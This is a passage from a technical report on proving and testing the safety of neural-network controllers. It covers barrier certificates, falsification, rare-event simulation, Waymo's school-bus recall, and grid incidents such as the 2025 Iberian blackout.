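B(next state) ≤ λ·B(x) for every safe state, where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1

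The system starts with B at or below zero, and the third condition keeps B at or below zero after every step. The system can therefore never reach an unsafe state, where B is positive.

For the example car under full braking, B = v²/(2b) − d works, which is the barrier function used earlier as a filter with its sign reversed. At 20 m/s and 40 m from the obstacle, B is −6.7 m. The stopping distance and the gap shrink at the same rate under full braking, so B stays at −6.7 m until the car stops, 6.7 m short of the obstacle.

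A Lyapunov function works in a similar way but proves that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step.

Researchers usually don't know a suitable function for a neural policy in advance, so they train a second network to serve as the certificate. A program repeatedly searches for states that break one of the conditions, adds them to the training data and retrains the certificate, until a verifier confirms that none remain. Each condition involves at most one step of the system, so a verifier can check it with the same bounds and splits it uses for a single network. The first table includes two problem sets of this kind.

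The certificate's conditions are hard to check because they must hold throughout the state space instead of along a few paths. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for two variables but 10^12 for six. Failure to find a certificate does not show that the system is unsafe, because the training may have missed a suitable function.

### Repairing a certificate after deployment

A certificate becomes invalid when something new appears in the environment, such as a fallen rock in a mine where driverless trucks follow the same route every day. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) repair the certificate only near the new obstacle. They draw a box about twice the obstacle's size and keep the old policy and certificate outside it. Inside the box they try three methods in turn:

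1. Recalculate only the last layer of the certificate network, which is a quick linear optimisation.
2. Adjust the policy as well.
3. Retrain both networks within the box.

They check the conditions at grid points, with margins large enough to cover every point between them. Finally, they check that the old and new certificates fit together where the system enters and leaves the box.

In simulation, this worked for all five obstacles added to each of four control tasks. Retraining everything from scratch usually failed to finish within two hours. The times below are in seconds:

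| Task | Full retraining, first obstacle | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, third obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 | 68 | 14 |
| B2 | 1,310 | 50 | 11 |
| Mountain car | 1,114 | 322 | 29 |
| Pendulum | failed | 932 | 86 |

Later obstacles took less time because the program could reuse the previous repair. Lv and colleagues report that repair was on average 17.3 times faster than retraining in the three runs where retraining succeeded, with ratios from 3.5 to 26. After five obstacles, the policies earned 16.2% less reward on average than the original policy.

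The study also compared repair with a shield over 200 runs. On B1 with three obstacles, the shield intervened 1,354 times and used 573 s of computing, while the repairs took 96 s in total. The repaired system succeeded in every run and the shielded one in 97%. On B2, the shield took 159 s and succeeded in 99% of runs, while repair took 115 s and succeeded in 100%. A shield with a correct model should permit no violations, so the shield's failures are evidence about this one implementation.

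Whether a shield or a repair takes less total time depends on how often the system meets the obstacle. With one obstacle on B1, the shield added about 1.3 s to each run, while the repair took 68 s once, so repair took less total time after about 50 runs. On B2, this happened after about 100 runs. A shield can also act as soon as the system detects the obstacle, while a vehicle that needs a minute for a repair must first stop or rely on another safeguard. Lv and colleagues therefore recommend shields for obstacles that soon disappear, and repair for lasting changes in places that a system visits repeatedly.

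### What the proofs leave open

Many verifiers use exact arithmetic, while a deployed processor rounds after every operation. Ladner and colleagues had to set special rules for counterexamples so close to the limit that rounding could change the verdict. Leaving a margin between the proven bound and the limit usually solves this. In the two-neuron example, the proven bound of 0.3 is 0.05 below the limit of 0.35, and ordinary rounding errors are hundreds of thousands of times smaller than that margin. Compressing a network to 8-bit numbers for a cheap processor causes much larger changes, so engineers should verify the compressed network itself. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists tools for this.

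Errors in the physical model are more serious, and they undermine a proof just as they undermine a shield or filter. The model also includes the controller's timing. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the tool immrax models the controller as updating its command continuously, but the benchmark controllers hold each command for a fixed time. In the drone problem from VNN-COMP, the physics is modeled by a trained network that approximates the real equations, so the proof does not cover the network's approximation error.

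A proof also covers only the properties that somebody wrote down. A car that is proven to keep its distance from the car ahead may still follow that car into a closed lane. Some requirements are hard to express in the languages that verifiers accept, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists this limit and scalability among the field's current challenges.

Networks that take camera images as input are the hardest to verify. Engineers would like to prove that a network detects a pedestrian in every image that contains one, but nobody can define that set of images mathematically. Zheng and colleagues observe that safety requirements concern objects and their positions, not pixels. Researchers therefore often prove something weaker, for example that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel of a particular photograph changes by more than 1/255 of the brightness range.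 Such a proof rules out some deliberate attacks but gives little assurance that the network will detect a pedestrian in dark clothes at night.

Proofs about camera movement are also limited. In one VNN-COMP problem set, an indoor camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre, and the winning tool proved 93 of the 100 properties. A car at 20 m/s covers that distance in half a microsecond.

Another approach joins the network to an image generator. For a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, the generator turns the aircraft's position and heading into a camera image. The verifier can then check the combined system over all positions and headings in a range. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover a puddle or a parked vehicle that the generator never draws.

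### Verifying the policy or only a safeguard

The argument for verifying the policy itself is that it prevents bad commands instead of correcting them at the last moment. A filter may face conflicting limits, and a fallback can itself cause harm, as in the Cruise crash. Counterexamples show developers where to retrain. A proof about the policy can also establish that a vehicle reaches its goal, which a shield that only blocks actions cannot guarantee. Verifying small networks takes little time. Even if every ACAS Xu check used its full 116 s, all 186 would take about six hours, so a team could repeat them overnight after each retraining.

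Verifying only a safeguard, such as a shield of the kind Cano and colleagues compute, yields a proof that does not depend on the network and so still holds after the network is retrained. It also avoids the difficulty of scaling proofs to larger networks and inputs. The controllers in the ARCH-COMP table have at most 512 hidden neurons and receive a few exact measurements, while an end-to-end driving network has millions of parameters and receives images. Zheng and colleagues favour concentrating proofs on components and interfaces whose correct behaviour people can state precisely.

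For large driving networks, the case for a safeguard is clearly stronger at present than the case for verifying the network, because no available tool can prove much about how the network behaves in closed loop. For a small controller with a few measured inputs, engineers can verify the network and add a safeguard, which will then have less to correct. In either case, the proof assumes that the measurements are right.

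## Testing before release and checking repairs

Because a proof holds only for a model, engineers also run the system and look for failures. They usually start with cheap, harmless tests and work towards real operation:

| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation of chosen scenarios | the policy and its safeguards | wrong behaviour in situations somebody thought of |
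| Automated search | the same | failures in situations nobody thought of |
| Injected faults and delays | the same | safeguards that respond wrongly or too late |
| Hardware in the loop | also the onboard computer and its connections | missed deadlines, rounding errors, lost messages |
| Running without authority | everything except the effect of the commands | false alarms, disagreements with the existing controller |
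| Limited release | everything, on a small scale | problems that the earlier stages missed |

Engineers inject faults by freezing a sensor, dropping messages or crashing the monitor, then check that the system still reaches a safe state. They can also replace the learned controller with a program that always sends the worst available command. This tests the safeguards, which ordinary test drives rarely trigger when the controller is good.

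The braking delay a car can tolerate depends on what the learned controller is doing at the time. The switching rule described earlier allows for brakes responding 0.2 s late and hands over to the fallback at 42.5 m. If the learned controller holds a steady 20 m/s, the car still stops in time with a delay of up to 0.36 s. If the controller accelerates at 3 m/s² before the brakes respond, the limit falls to 0.2 s. Testing delays only at constant speed would therefore overstate the margin, so engineers need to test them in combination with bad commands.

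In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the vehicle's own computer runs the controller while a simulator supplies the sensor signals and responds to the controller's commands in real time. A network that runs in 5 ms on a developer's workstation might occasionally take 150 ms on the vehicle's computer when other programs are busy, which is longer than the example car's 100 ms cycle.

A new controller can then run without control of the car, which is often called shadow mode. It receives live measurements, but its commands are only logged while the existing controller or a human driver stays in charge. This works well for measuring false alarms on real roads but poorly for finding errors that build up. If the new controller steers slightly too far left, the car stays in its lane because the new controller's commands have no effect, and the next camera image is a familiar one again. Engineers can partly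 make up for this by starting a simulation from each serious disagreement between the new controller and whoever is driving.

In a limited release, the controller finally operates a few vehicles in easy conditions. The company should decide beforehand which events would stop the release.

### Searching for counterexamples

Falsification is an automated search for an input that makes the system break its specification. Most tools use robustness, the margin by which a record satisfies a formula, as their guide:

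1. Choose an input, such as a sequence of pedal positions or the movements of another car.
2. Simulate the system and compute the robustness of the result.
3. Use the results so far to choose an input that should give a lower robustness.
4. Stop when the robustness is negative, which means a counterexample, or when the budget runs out.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated car and the rule always[0,20] (speed ≤ 120). Each input consists of seven throttle values and three brake values spread over 50 s, so the search has ten dimensions. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the first 20 s, and the robustness is about 0.4. With full throttle throughout, the peak is 120.2 and the robustness is about −0.2, so this input is a counterexample.

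The study compared search tools on 21 rules from the falsification category of ARCH-COMP. Each tool had ten attempts per rule and up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. FReaK, the strongest of the existing tools, learns a simplified model of the system and uses it to pick the next input. The new tool asks a large language model to propose inputs, with a budget of only 100 simulations. The table gives the number of successful attempts and, in brackets, the average number of simulations they took:

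| System and rule | FReaK | Language model | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, speed limit (AT1) | 10 (4.8) | 10 (1.0) | 0 |
| Car, gear changes (AT51) | 10 (8.7) | 0 | 1 (923) |
| Neural-network controller (NN) | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97) | 10 (38.6) |
| Neural-network controller (NNx) | 10 (192.3) | 10 (1.0) | 0 |
| Steam condenser with a neural controller (SC) | 10 (45.1) | 0 | 0 |

The language model had the best or joint best result on 14 of the 21 rules. It does well when the inputs have meaningful names, because it can infer from them that full throttle and no braking will make a car go fast. It did badly on the gear rule, where robustness stays at fixed levels such as 0.5 and so does not guide the search. Using fewer simulations does not always save time, since the strongest language model took about 82 s per step on the car problems.

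A search that finds no violations is weak evidence of safety. On the steam condenser, random testing found no violation in 15,000 simulations, while another search method, FReaK, found one in about 45. Engineers should therefore use several kinds of search and try them on systems with known faults.

Testers also cannot assume that a controller that passes a hard test will pass easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that this assumption was false for eight autopilots, so a search confined to extreme situations can miss failures in mild ones. Searching around near misses is more promising. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) found many near misses in simulated drives that had ended without a failure, and small changes to the situation often turned them into failures.

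### Looking for likely failures

A counterexample may depend on something absurdly improbable, such as six drivers swerving at the same instant. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied to a prototype system for avoiding aircraft collisions, looks for the most likely path to failure instead. In symbols, it chooses the disturbances a_0, …, a_t to

maximise P(s_0, a_0, …, s_t, a_t), subject to s_t being a failure

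where s_0, …, s_t are the simulated states. A reinforcement-learning program picks the disturbances step by step. It receives a higher reward for likelier disturbances and for reaching a failure.

Suppose a car crashes if one distance reading is 4 standard deviations too high, or if three readings in a row are each 2 standard deviations too high. With normally distributed errors, an error of z standard deviations lowers the logarithm of the probability by z²/2. The single large error lowers it by 8, and the three smaller errors together lower it by 6. The three smaller errors are therefore about e² ≈ 7 times as likely as the large one, so developers should probably deal with them first.

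Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing tends to find crashes that no car could have avoided, and to find the same type repeatedly. They found a wider range of failures when they added knowledge about driving to the search. One way to do this is to reward only crashes in which the car itself broke a rule, such as keeping a safe following distance.

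A recent version works on systems the tester cannot see inside. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) trained a program to steer several simulated ships into a ship that has a collision-avoidance system. The reward discourages abrupt turns so that the ships the program steers behave realistically. The trained program also worked after the team replaced the collision-avoidance system with another version, so it would be useful for retesting after an update.

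### How little failure-free operation proves

If failures occur at a constant rate r per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn), which is 5% when rn = ln 20 ≈ 3. After n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure with more than 95% probability.

| Rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 vehicles running day and night |
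|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 4 months |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | about 340 years |

The last row is the level that aviation authorities commonly require for catastrophic failures. A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, which increases the required test time from 3 billion hours to 4.7 billion.

Road deaths are more frequent, at roughly 1.2 per 100 million vehicle miles in the United States, but still hard to measure. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) puts Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At that pace, 250 million miles would take almost two and a half years, during which the company would normally release many software updates.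 Strictly speaking, each update restarts the count unless engineers can show that the change does not affect the risk.

The bound also applies only to the conditions in the test. In the speed-limit example, 15,000 random inputs without a violation put the violation rate below about 1 in 5,000 for such inputs, but the rate could be higher when a driver holds the accelerator down.

### Estimating rare failures in simulation

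Simulation makes it easy to add hours of testing. Ten thousand simulators, each running ten times faster than real time, would cover 3 billion hours in about three and a half years. That is still too slow for a team that updates its software every few weeks, so engineers use rare-event methods, which concentrate the computing on dangerous situations and then correct the results for that bias.

In importance sampling, engineers simulate a rare event more often than it really occurs and give each resulting failure less weight. Suppose a pedestrian steps out close to the car on one trip in a million. The simulator makes this happen on one trip in ten, which is 100,000 times as often, so each resulting crash counts as 1/100,000 of a crash. If 10,000 simulated trips contain 20 such crashes, the estimated risk is 20/(10,000 × 100,000), or 2 in 100 million trips. Ordinary simulation would need 50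 million trips, on average, to produce one such crash.

Splitting restarts the simulation from its near misses. If 1 trip in 100 comes within 5 m of a collision, 1 in 100 runs restarted from there comes within 1 m, and 1 in 100 runs restarted from that point crashes, the risk of a crash is about one in a million per trip. Estimating this with 10,000 runs at each of the three levels takes 30,000 runs.

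Both methods depend on the probabilities that engineers put in. If pedestrians step out ten times as often as assumed, the true risk from this cause is ten times the estimate. The simulator must also reproduce how the sensors, the brakes and other people behave in the rare situations, and matching everyday driving well does not show that it does. The estimate also omits failures that cannot occur in the simulator. For example, a simulator whose school buses have no stop arms will never show a car driving past an extended stop arm.

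### Deciding whether a repair worked

Engineers start a repair by replaying the recorded incident in a simulator with the old software to check that it fails again. If the old software passes, the simulation has left out something that caused the failure, and a pass by the new software is only weak evidence that the repair works.

The team should then state what would count as fixed before it sees any results, so that it isn't tempted to accept whatever improvement turns up. Suppose a car wrongly passes a stopped school bus once in every 500 encounters, and after the repair it handles 500 encounters correctly. An unrepaired car would do the same about 37% of the time, so the result is very weak evidence that the repair worked. By the 3/n bound, it takes 1,500 encounters without an error to show that the rate has fallen below the old one, and 15,000 to show that it has fallen to a tenth of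 it. A team can reach such numbers in simulation or on a test track, where it can stage the encounters.

On the road, the team has to count exposures as well as incidents, because the number of incidents also changes with fleet size, season and routes.

A repair can also introduce new failures. A car that has learned to wait for school buses might wait for hours behind one that is parked and empty. Engineers should run the old and new versions through the same large set of scenarios and examine every case that got worse. Lee describes a variant of adaptive stress testing that searches for failures that occur in one version but not the other. Monitoring must also continue after release. Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again months after its construction-zone repair.

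### Waymo and the school buses

The failures that led to Waymo's school-bus recall began after a software update. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. When a car had stopped or was stopping for a school bus, the updated software sometimes determined that the car was in the way, and the car drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The filing does not specify whether the prediction method was a trained network, though such methods usually are. In the terms used earlier, the ranking was already wrong before the update because it put clearing the way above staying stopped, and the new predictions exposed the error.

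Waymo released the update widely in mid-September. On 22 September a car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around its front and past its extended stop arm while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo identified the fault that month and installed a correction in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The filing mentions "successful validation" but does not describe the tests or give the pass mark.

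In an email on 24 November, an NHTSA official asked Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented, and whether the company would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district's police said Waymo refused to halt operations while it resolved the problem (Fox Business, *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*).

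Waymo announced the recall on 5 December and filed it on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software. Shepardson (2025) reported in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* that Waymo said the updates had meaningfully improved performance. In the filing, Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations, the last on 14 November, and to no collisions.

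Austin officials pointed to at least three more incidents after the update, according to The Washington Times (2025). In the case described earlier, on 12 January 2026, a remote assistant wrongly told a car that the bus had no active signals. The NTSB lists another incident two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route. By late January, the Austin district had counted 23 incidents and Atlanta's schools had counted nine, Education Week (2026) reported.

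On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said it had finished the software update. NHTSA will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

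The districts' published counts do not account for NHTSA's majority. Of the 32 incidents on record in late January, 25 were already known by early December. The remaining incidents may be later ones or ones Waymo reported itself. Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA's filing marks the number of manufacturer reports and the total as confidential.

### Judging the school-bus repair

Even with the totals, a majority after the repair would not show that the repair failed. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, while almost a year passed between the end of the update and the query. Two invented cases show how much depends on the number of encounters with stopped school buses:

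| Period | Encounters | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 10,000 | 20 | 1 in 500 |
| After, case A | 40,000 | 24 | 1 in 1,667 |
| After, case B | 5,000 | 24 | 1 in 208 |

In both cases, 24 of the 44 violations came after the repair, but the cars had become more than three times as reliable in case A and less than half as reliable in case B.

Waymo's reply also omits how many stopped school buses its cars encountered. The months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or witness catches it and someone decides to issue one. If Waymo's cars had met 15,000 stopped school buses in that time without a violation, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate would be 1 in 5,000, which would strongly support the company's position. With 300 encounters, the bound would be 1 in 100, which would be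 much weaker support.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA told Waymo to state how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. NHTSA requested the software version for every incident, but only a single total of encounters for each vehicle. To compare incident rates before and after the repair, investigators also need the encounters split by software version, and preferably by city and week.

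The staged update could in principle have allowed a fair comparison, because for 12 days some cars had the new software and others did not. But there were only 12 citations in about seven weeks. At that rate, about three would be expected in 12 days, too few to tell the two groups apart.

Investigators also need to know what caused each violation. The correction stopped cars from driving on to get out of a bus's way, but it could not stop a remote assistant from giving a wrong answer. Children at the roadside may therefore face a similar risk from another fault even after the original one is fixed. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reports that Atlanta's count begins in May 2025, three months before the faulty release, so any incident before the release must have had a different cause.

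Investigators should use more than the cars' own logs to count encounters, because those logs can miss any bus that a car failed to recognise. They would get an independent count by matching the positions of Waymo's cars with footage from bus-mounted cameras and the buses' records of when they extended their stop arms.

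## Specifying fast control in power grids

A bad command at one power plant can make others disconnect within seconds, so grid operators have less room to experiment than a robotaxi company, which can try a repair on a few cars before updating the rest. The specification for a grid controller therefore has to cover its effect on other controllers as well as its own behaviour. Most of the evidence about failures comes from conventional controllers.

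### Frequency, voltage and reactive power

Frequency is the number of cycles per second of the alternating current, nominally 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. It is almost the same across a connected grid. It rises when plants supply more power than customers use and falls when they supply less.

Voltage differs from place to place and depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the source and the electric and magnetic fields of lines, motors and coils without doing any net work. Engineers measure reactive power in vars, or in millions of vars (Mvar) for large plants. Equipment lowers the voltage nearby when it absorbs reactive power and raises it when it supplies reactive power. Long lines also supply reactive power when they are lightly loaded, so voltage tends to rise when the grid as a whole is lightly loaded.

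The fast layers of frequency control are automatic, while voltage control combines automatic and manual actions. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) lists switching lines, reactors and capacitors and adjusting transformers as manual actions. The automatic ones include changes in the reactive power of generators and of the converter stations on direct-current links.

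### Where learned models issue commands

In control rooms, AI mostly forecasts and advises. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, lists two current uses of machine learning: forecasting the behaviour of batteries and flexible loads, and detecting anomalies in market prices. Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) describes a pilot of generative AI that begins with managing outages. The research institute EPRI (2026) has built a tool that uses a language model to explain alarms to operators.

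In the clearest field test of a data-driven controller, the 2025 study *Grid-Connected, Data-Driven Inverter Control* connected a 25 kVA inverter to Munich's distribution grid. The controller sent a command every 10 ms to a faster current controller, which ran every 0.2 ms. When the experimenters raised the target for active power from zero to 80% of the inverter's rating, or about 20 kW, the output reached it without overshooting. This shows that such a controller can work on a real grid. However, a single inverter of this size has little effect on the grid's voltage, so the test is weak evidence of how a region full of them would behave.

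A larger system ran in the control centre of China's Jiangsu Electric Power Company. According to *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, the prototype exchanged data with the energy management system every 5 minutes and computed an action in under 20 ms. The reported evidence that it works comes from numerical studies using snapshots of the real grid, which are weaker evidence than a record of equipment carrying out its commands. The 5-minute cycle would leave time for an operator to approve each action.

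Sandia National Laboratories tested an AI voltage controller with real inverters and batteries connected to a simulated grid. TMCnet's *AI Slashes Grid Outage Impact with Millisecond Emergency Response* describes an emergency control system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that learned from thousands of simulated failures and responds within milliseconds. The laboratory was preparing to extend it to larger grid models.

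### Voltage control in simulation

Most studies of learned voltage control use standard models of distribution networks, the local grids that deliver power to customers. *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution* (2026) used one with 33 connection points (buses). Each device measured its local voltage every minute and adjusted its reactive power in proportion to the error, using a learned gain that set how strongly it reacted. The learned gain reduced voltage deviations by 31% compared with a fixed gain, but used 8% more reactive power. The fixed-gain controller occasionally broke the voltage limits, but it would still be a natural fallback because it has the same structure and engineers can analyse it beforehand.

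A 2024 study of safe reinforcement learning trained a voltage-control policy with an augmented Lagrangian method and tested it on networks of 33, 69 and 118 buses. Such methods penalise violations during training and raise the penalty while violations continue. Like other training penalties, this does not replace a filter or fallback. The study's grid data had one point every 15 minutes, which is too coarse to test how the policy responds to a voltage that rises within seconds.

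*Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) goes further by offering guarantees that the grid stays within its limits. It uses a neural network for feedback control of solar inverters on a simulated 20 kV grid. As with a safety filter, the guarantee is only as reliable as the grid model it is based on.

*RL2Grid* (2025) is a set of simulated control tasks that grid operators from France, Britain and Germany helped to design, using their safety constraints and rules of thumb. It reports that existing reinforcement-learning methods struggle with the grid's complex dynamics and hard physical limits.

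### Plants that hold a fixed power factor

A specification can make voltage problems worse even when every plant follows it. Spain required its wind and solar plants to hold a fixed power factor, the ratio of active power to total (apparent) power. The reactive power Q that a plant absorbs is then proportional to its active power P. At a power factor of 0.98,

Q = P × tan(arccos 0.98) ≈ 0.203 × P

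so a plant producing 100 MW absorbs about 20 Mvar, and at 50 MW it absorbs only about 10. If ten such plants halve their output together, the grid loses about 100 Mvar of absorption. The effect on voltage depends on how stiff the grid is at that point, which engineers express as its short-circuit power. As a rough rule, the relative rise in voltage is the lost absorption divided by the short-circuit power. At an invented value of 5,000 MVA, the rise is 100/5,000 = 2%, or 8 kV on a 400 kV grid.

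If the higher voltage then makes a plant disconnect, the plant stops absorbing reactive power and the voltage rises again. Each disconnection makes further ones more likely, even though no plant has broken the power-factor rule.

A plant that controls voltage responds to the voltage itself. It might absorb 10 Mvar for every 1% above 400 kV, up to a limit of 33 Mvar. At 412 kV, which is 3% high, it absorbs 30 Mvar whether it is producing 100 MW or 50 MW. Its inverters need a rating of only about 105 MVA to absorb 33 Mvar at the full output of 100 MW. EPRI (2025) notes that Spain had required this capability for many years without using it, and that the system operator planned to start using it in late 2025.

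### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the final report by the association of European transmission operators, calls it Europe's first blackout caused by excessive voltage. POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives a detailed account of the report. The main events were:

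| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | Power and voltage oscillate at 0.63 Hz, driven by converters in southern Spain |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | Large parts of the European grid swing against each other at 0.2 Hz |
| from 12:32:00 | Voltage rises; large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
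| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect, removing another 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the grid collapses |

Operators had damped the earlier oscillations by reducing exports and switching lines on, which also raised the voltage because the lines then carried less power. Because the plants' power factor was fixed, they absorbed less reactive power as their output fell. At a power factor of 0.98, the 500 MW reduction alone would have removed about 100 Mvar of absorption. The three groups of plants that disconnected, about 2,010 MW in all, would have removed another 400 Mvar.

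Some plants also disconnected sooner than they should have. Gouverneur reports that the first transformer tripped on overvoltage protection while the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV. That is within the usual European range of 380 to 420 kV, and Spain allowed up to 435 kV. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) explains that some protection measured voltage away from the connection point or acted without delay. A brief local voltage rise could therefore disconnect a plant the grid needed.

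Spain's wide operating voltage range left little margin even for plants with correct settings, since plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Large conventional plants also did less than they should have to control voltage, and small rooftop systems switched off as the voltage rose.

Reactors could have absorbed more reactive power, but operators had to switch them by hand. They had disconnected some during the oscillations, when the voltage was low. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and the operators could not connect the rest in time. The first large disconnection came 57 s after the voltage began to rise, and the loss of synchronism came at 79 s. A learned controller that acted once a minute, like the one in the 33-bus study, would have had one or two chances to respond.

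Automatic load shedding worked as designed, but it was built for low frequency. It cannot correct high voltage, because disconnecting customers reduces the load on power lines and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power. POWER Magazine reports that the panel's simulations showed larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the stabilising effect of heavy spinning machines, would not have kept the grid synchronised with Europe.

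ENTSO-E lists no learned controller among the causes. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) notes that some disconnections remain unexplained because plant owners had no fault records. Still, the established faults lie in fixed rules, protection settings and manual switching.

Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, disputes its share of the blame, arguing that reactors are static equipment and cannot replace the dynamic control that certain plants had to provide. It has a point, because a reactor changes the voltage in steps while a plant can adjust it continuously. The panel still recommends switching reactors automatically, which seems right because automatic switching can act before a collapse, when a step change is far more useful.

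### The data centres in Virginia

In Virginia, the fast controllers that disconnected belonged to customers. NERC's *Incident Review*, by the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, examines a fault on a 230 kV line on 10 July 2024. After a fault, automatic equipment disconnects the line briefly and then reconnects it, in case the cause has gone. Here the fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another dip in voltage:

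| Dip | Seconds after the first | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 ms |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 ms |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 ms |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 ms |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 ms |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 ms |

The line's protection handled each dip correctly. But data centres in the area switched to backup power, and the grid lost about 1,500 MW of load. Most of it, about 1,260 MW, dropped off at the third dip and stayed off for hours. Some data centres count disturbances and typically switch to backup after three within a minute. They return to the grid only when someone reconnects them by hand. The first three dips added up to only 166 ms of low voltage.

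Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and voltage to 7% above nominal, and operators switched off capacitors to bring the voltage down. The damage was slight. It happened because nobody had checked the line's reconnection sequence and the counting rule together, although each worked as designed. Delaying every dip after the second by 45 s would have kept any three from falling within a minute, though with a margin of only 0.4 s in two cases. The utility could have chosen such a delay only if it had known about the counting rule.

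A larger loss followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and several other states, reports that data centres using 2,970 MW disconnected after a line failed. The lost load raised the voltage, and another 1,099 MW then disconnected. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the two losses combined. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes.

NERC's review traces the 2024 loss to backup-power controls and a fixed counting rule, and does not mention a learned model. Learned controllers could cause the same kind of loss if many of them used the same policy. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an engineer who designs power systems for data centres, argues that companies reused similar designs from campus to campus, so their equipment trips together.

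### When many controllers correct the same error

Controllers can also cause trouble by all trying to help. Suppose 20 plants see a voltage that is 4 kV too high, and each adjusts its reactive power once per cycle to remove a fraction g of the error. If N plants act at the same moment on the same measurement, the error e changes as

e_(k+1) = (1 − N × g) × e_k

| Share each plant corrects | One plant alone, next error | All 20 plants, next two errors |
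|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.84 kV | 0.8 kV, then 0.16 kV |
| 10% | 3.6 kV | −4 kV, then 4 kV |
| 15% | 3.4 kV | −8 kV, then 16 kV |

In every row, a single plant passes its test because the error shrinks. With 20 plants, the 10% setting makes the voltage swing forever, and the 15% setting makes the swings grow until equipment disconnects or reaches its limits. The error shrinks only if N × g is between 0 and 2, and delays in measurement or response usually narrow that range. A policy that learns its own gain therefore needs an upper limit on that gain, and the grid operator has to lower the limit as more plants join.

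A limit on how much power can disconnect at once is also necessary, but it is not enough. Continental Europe holds frequency reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW. Spain lost only about 2,500 MW before the grid fell out of step, but the loss of reactive power in one region pushed up the voltage.

### What grid bodies recommend

The European panel's advice applies to learned controllers as well as conventional ones. According to POWER Magazine, the panel recommends that plants control voltage where possible instead of holding a power factor, and that operators keep visible reserves of reactive power. It also recommends checking protection settings, smoothing out rapid changes in output and updating emergency plans to cover fast voltage rises. The panel describes these recommendations as voluntary.

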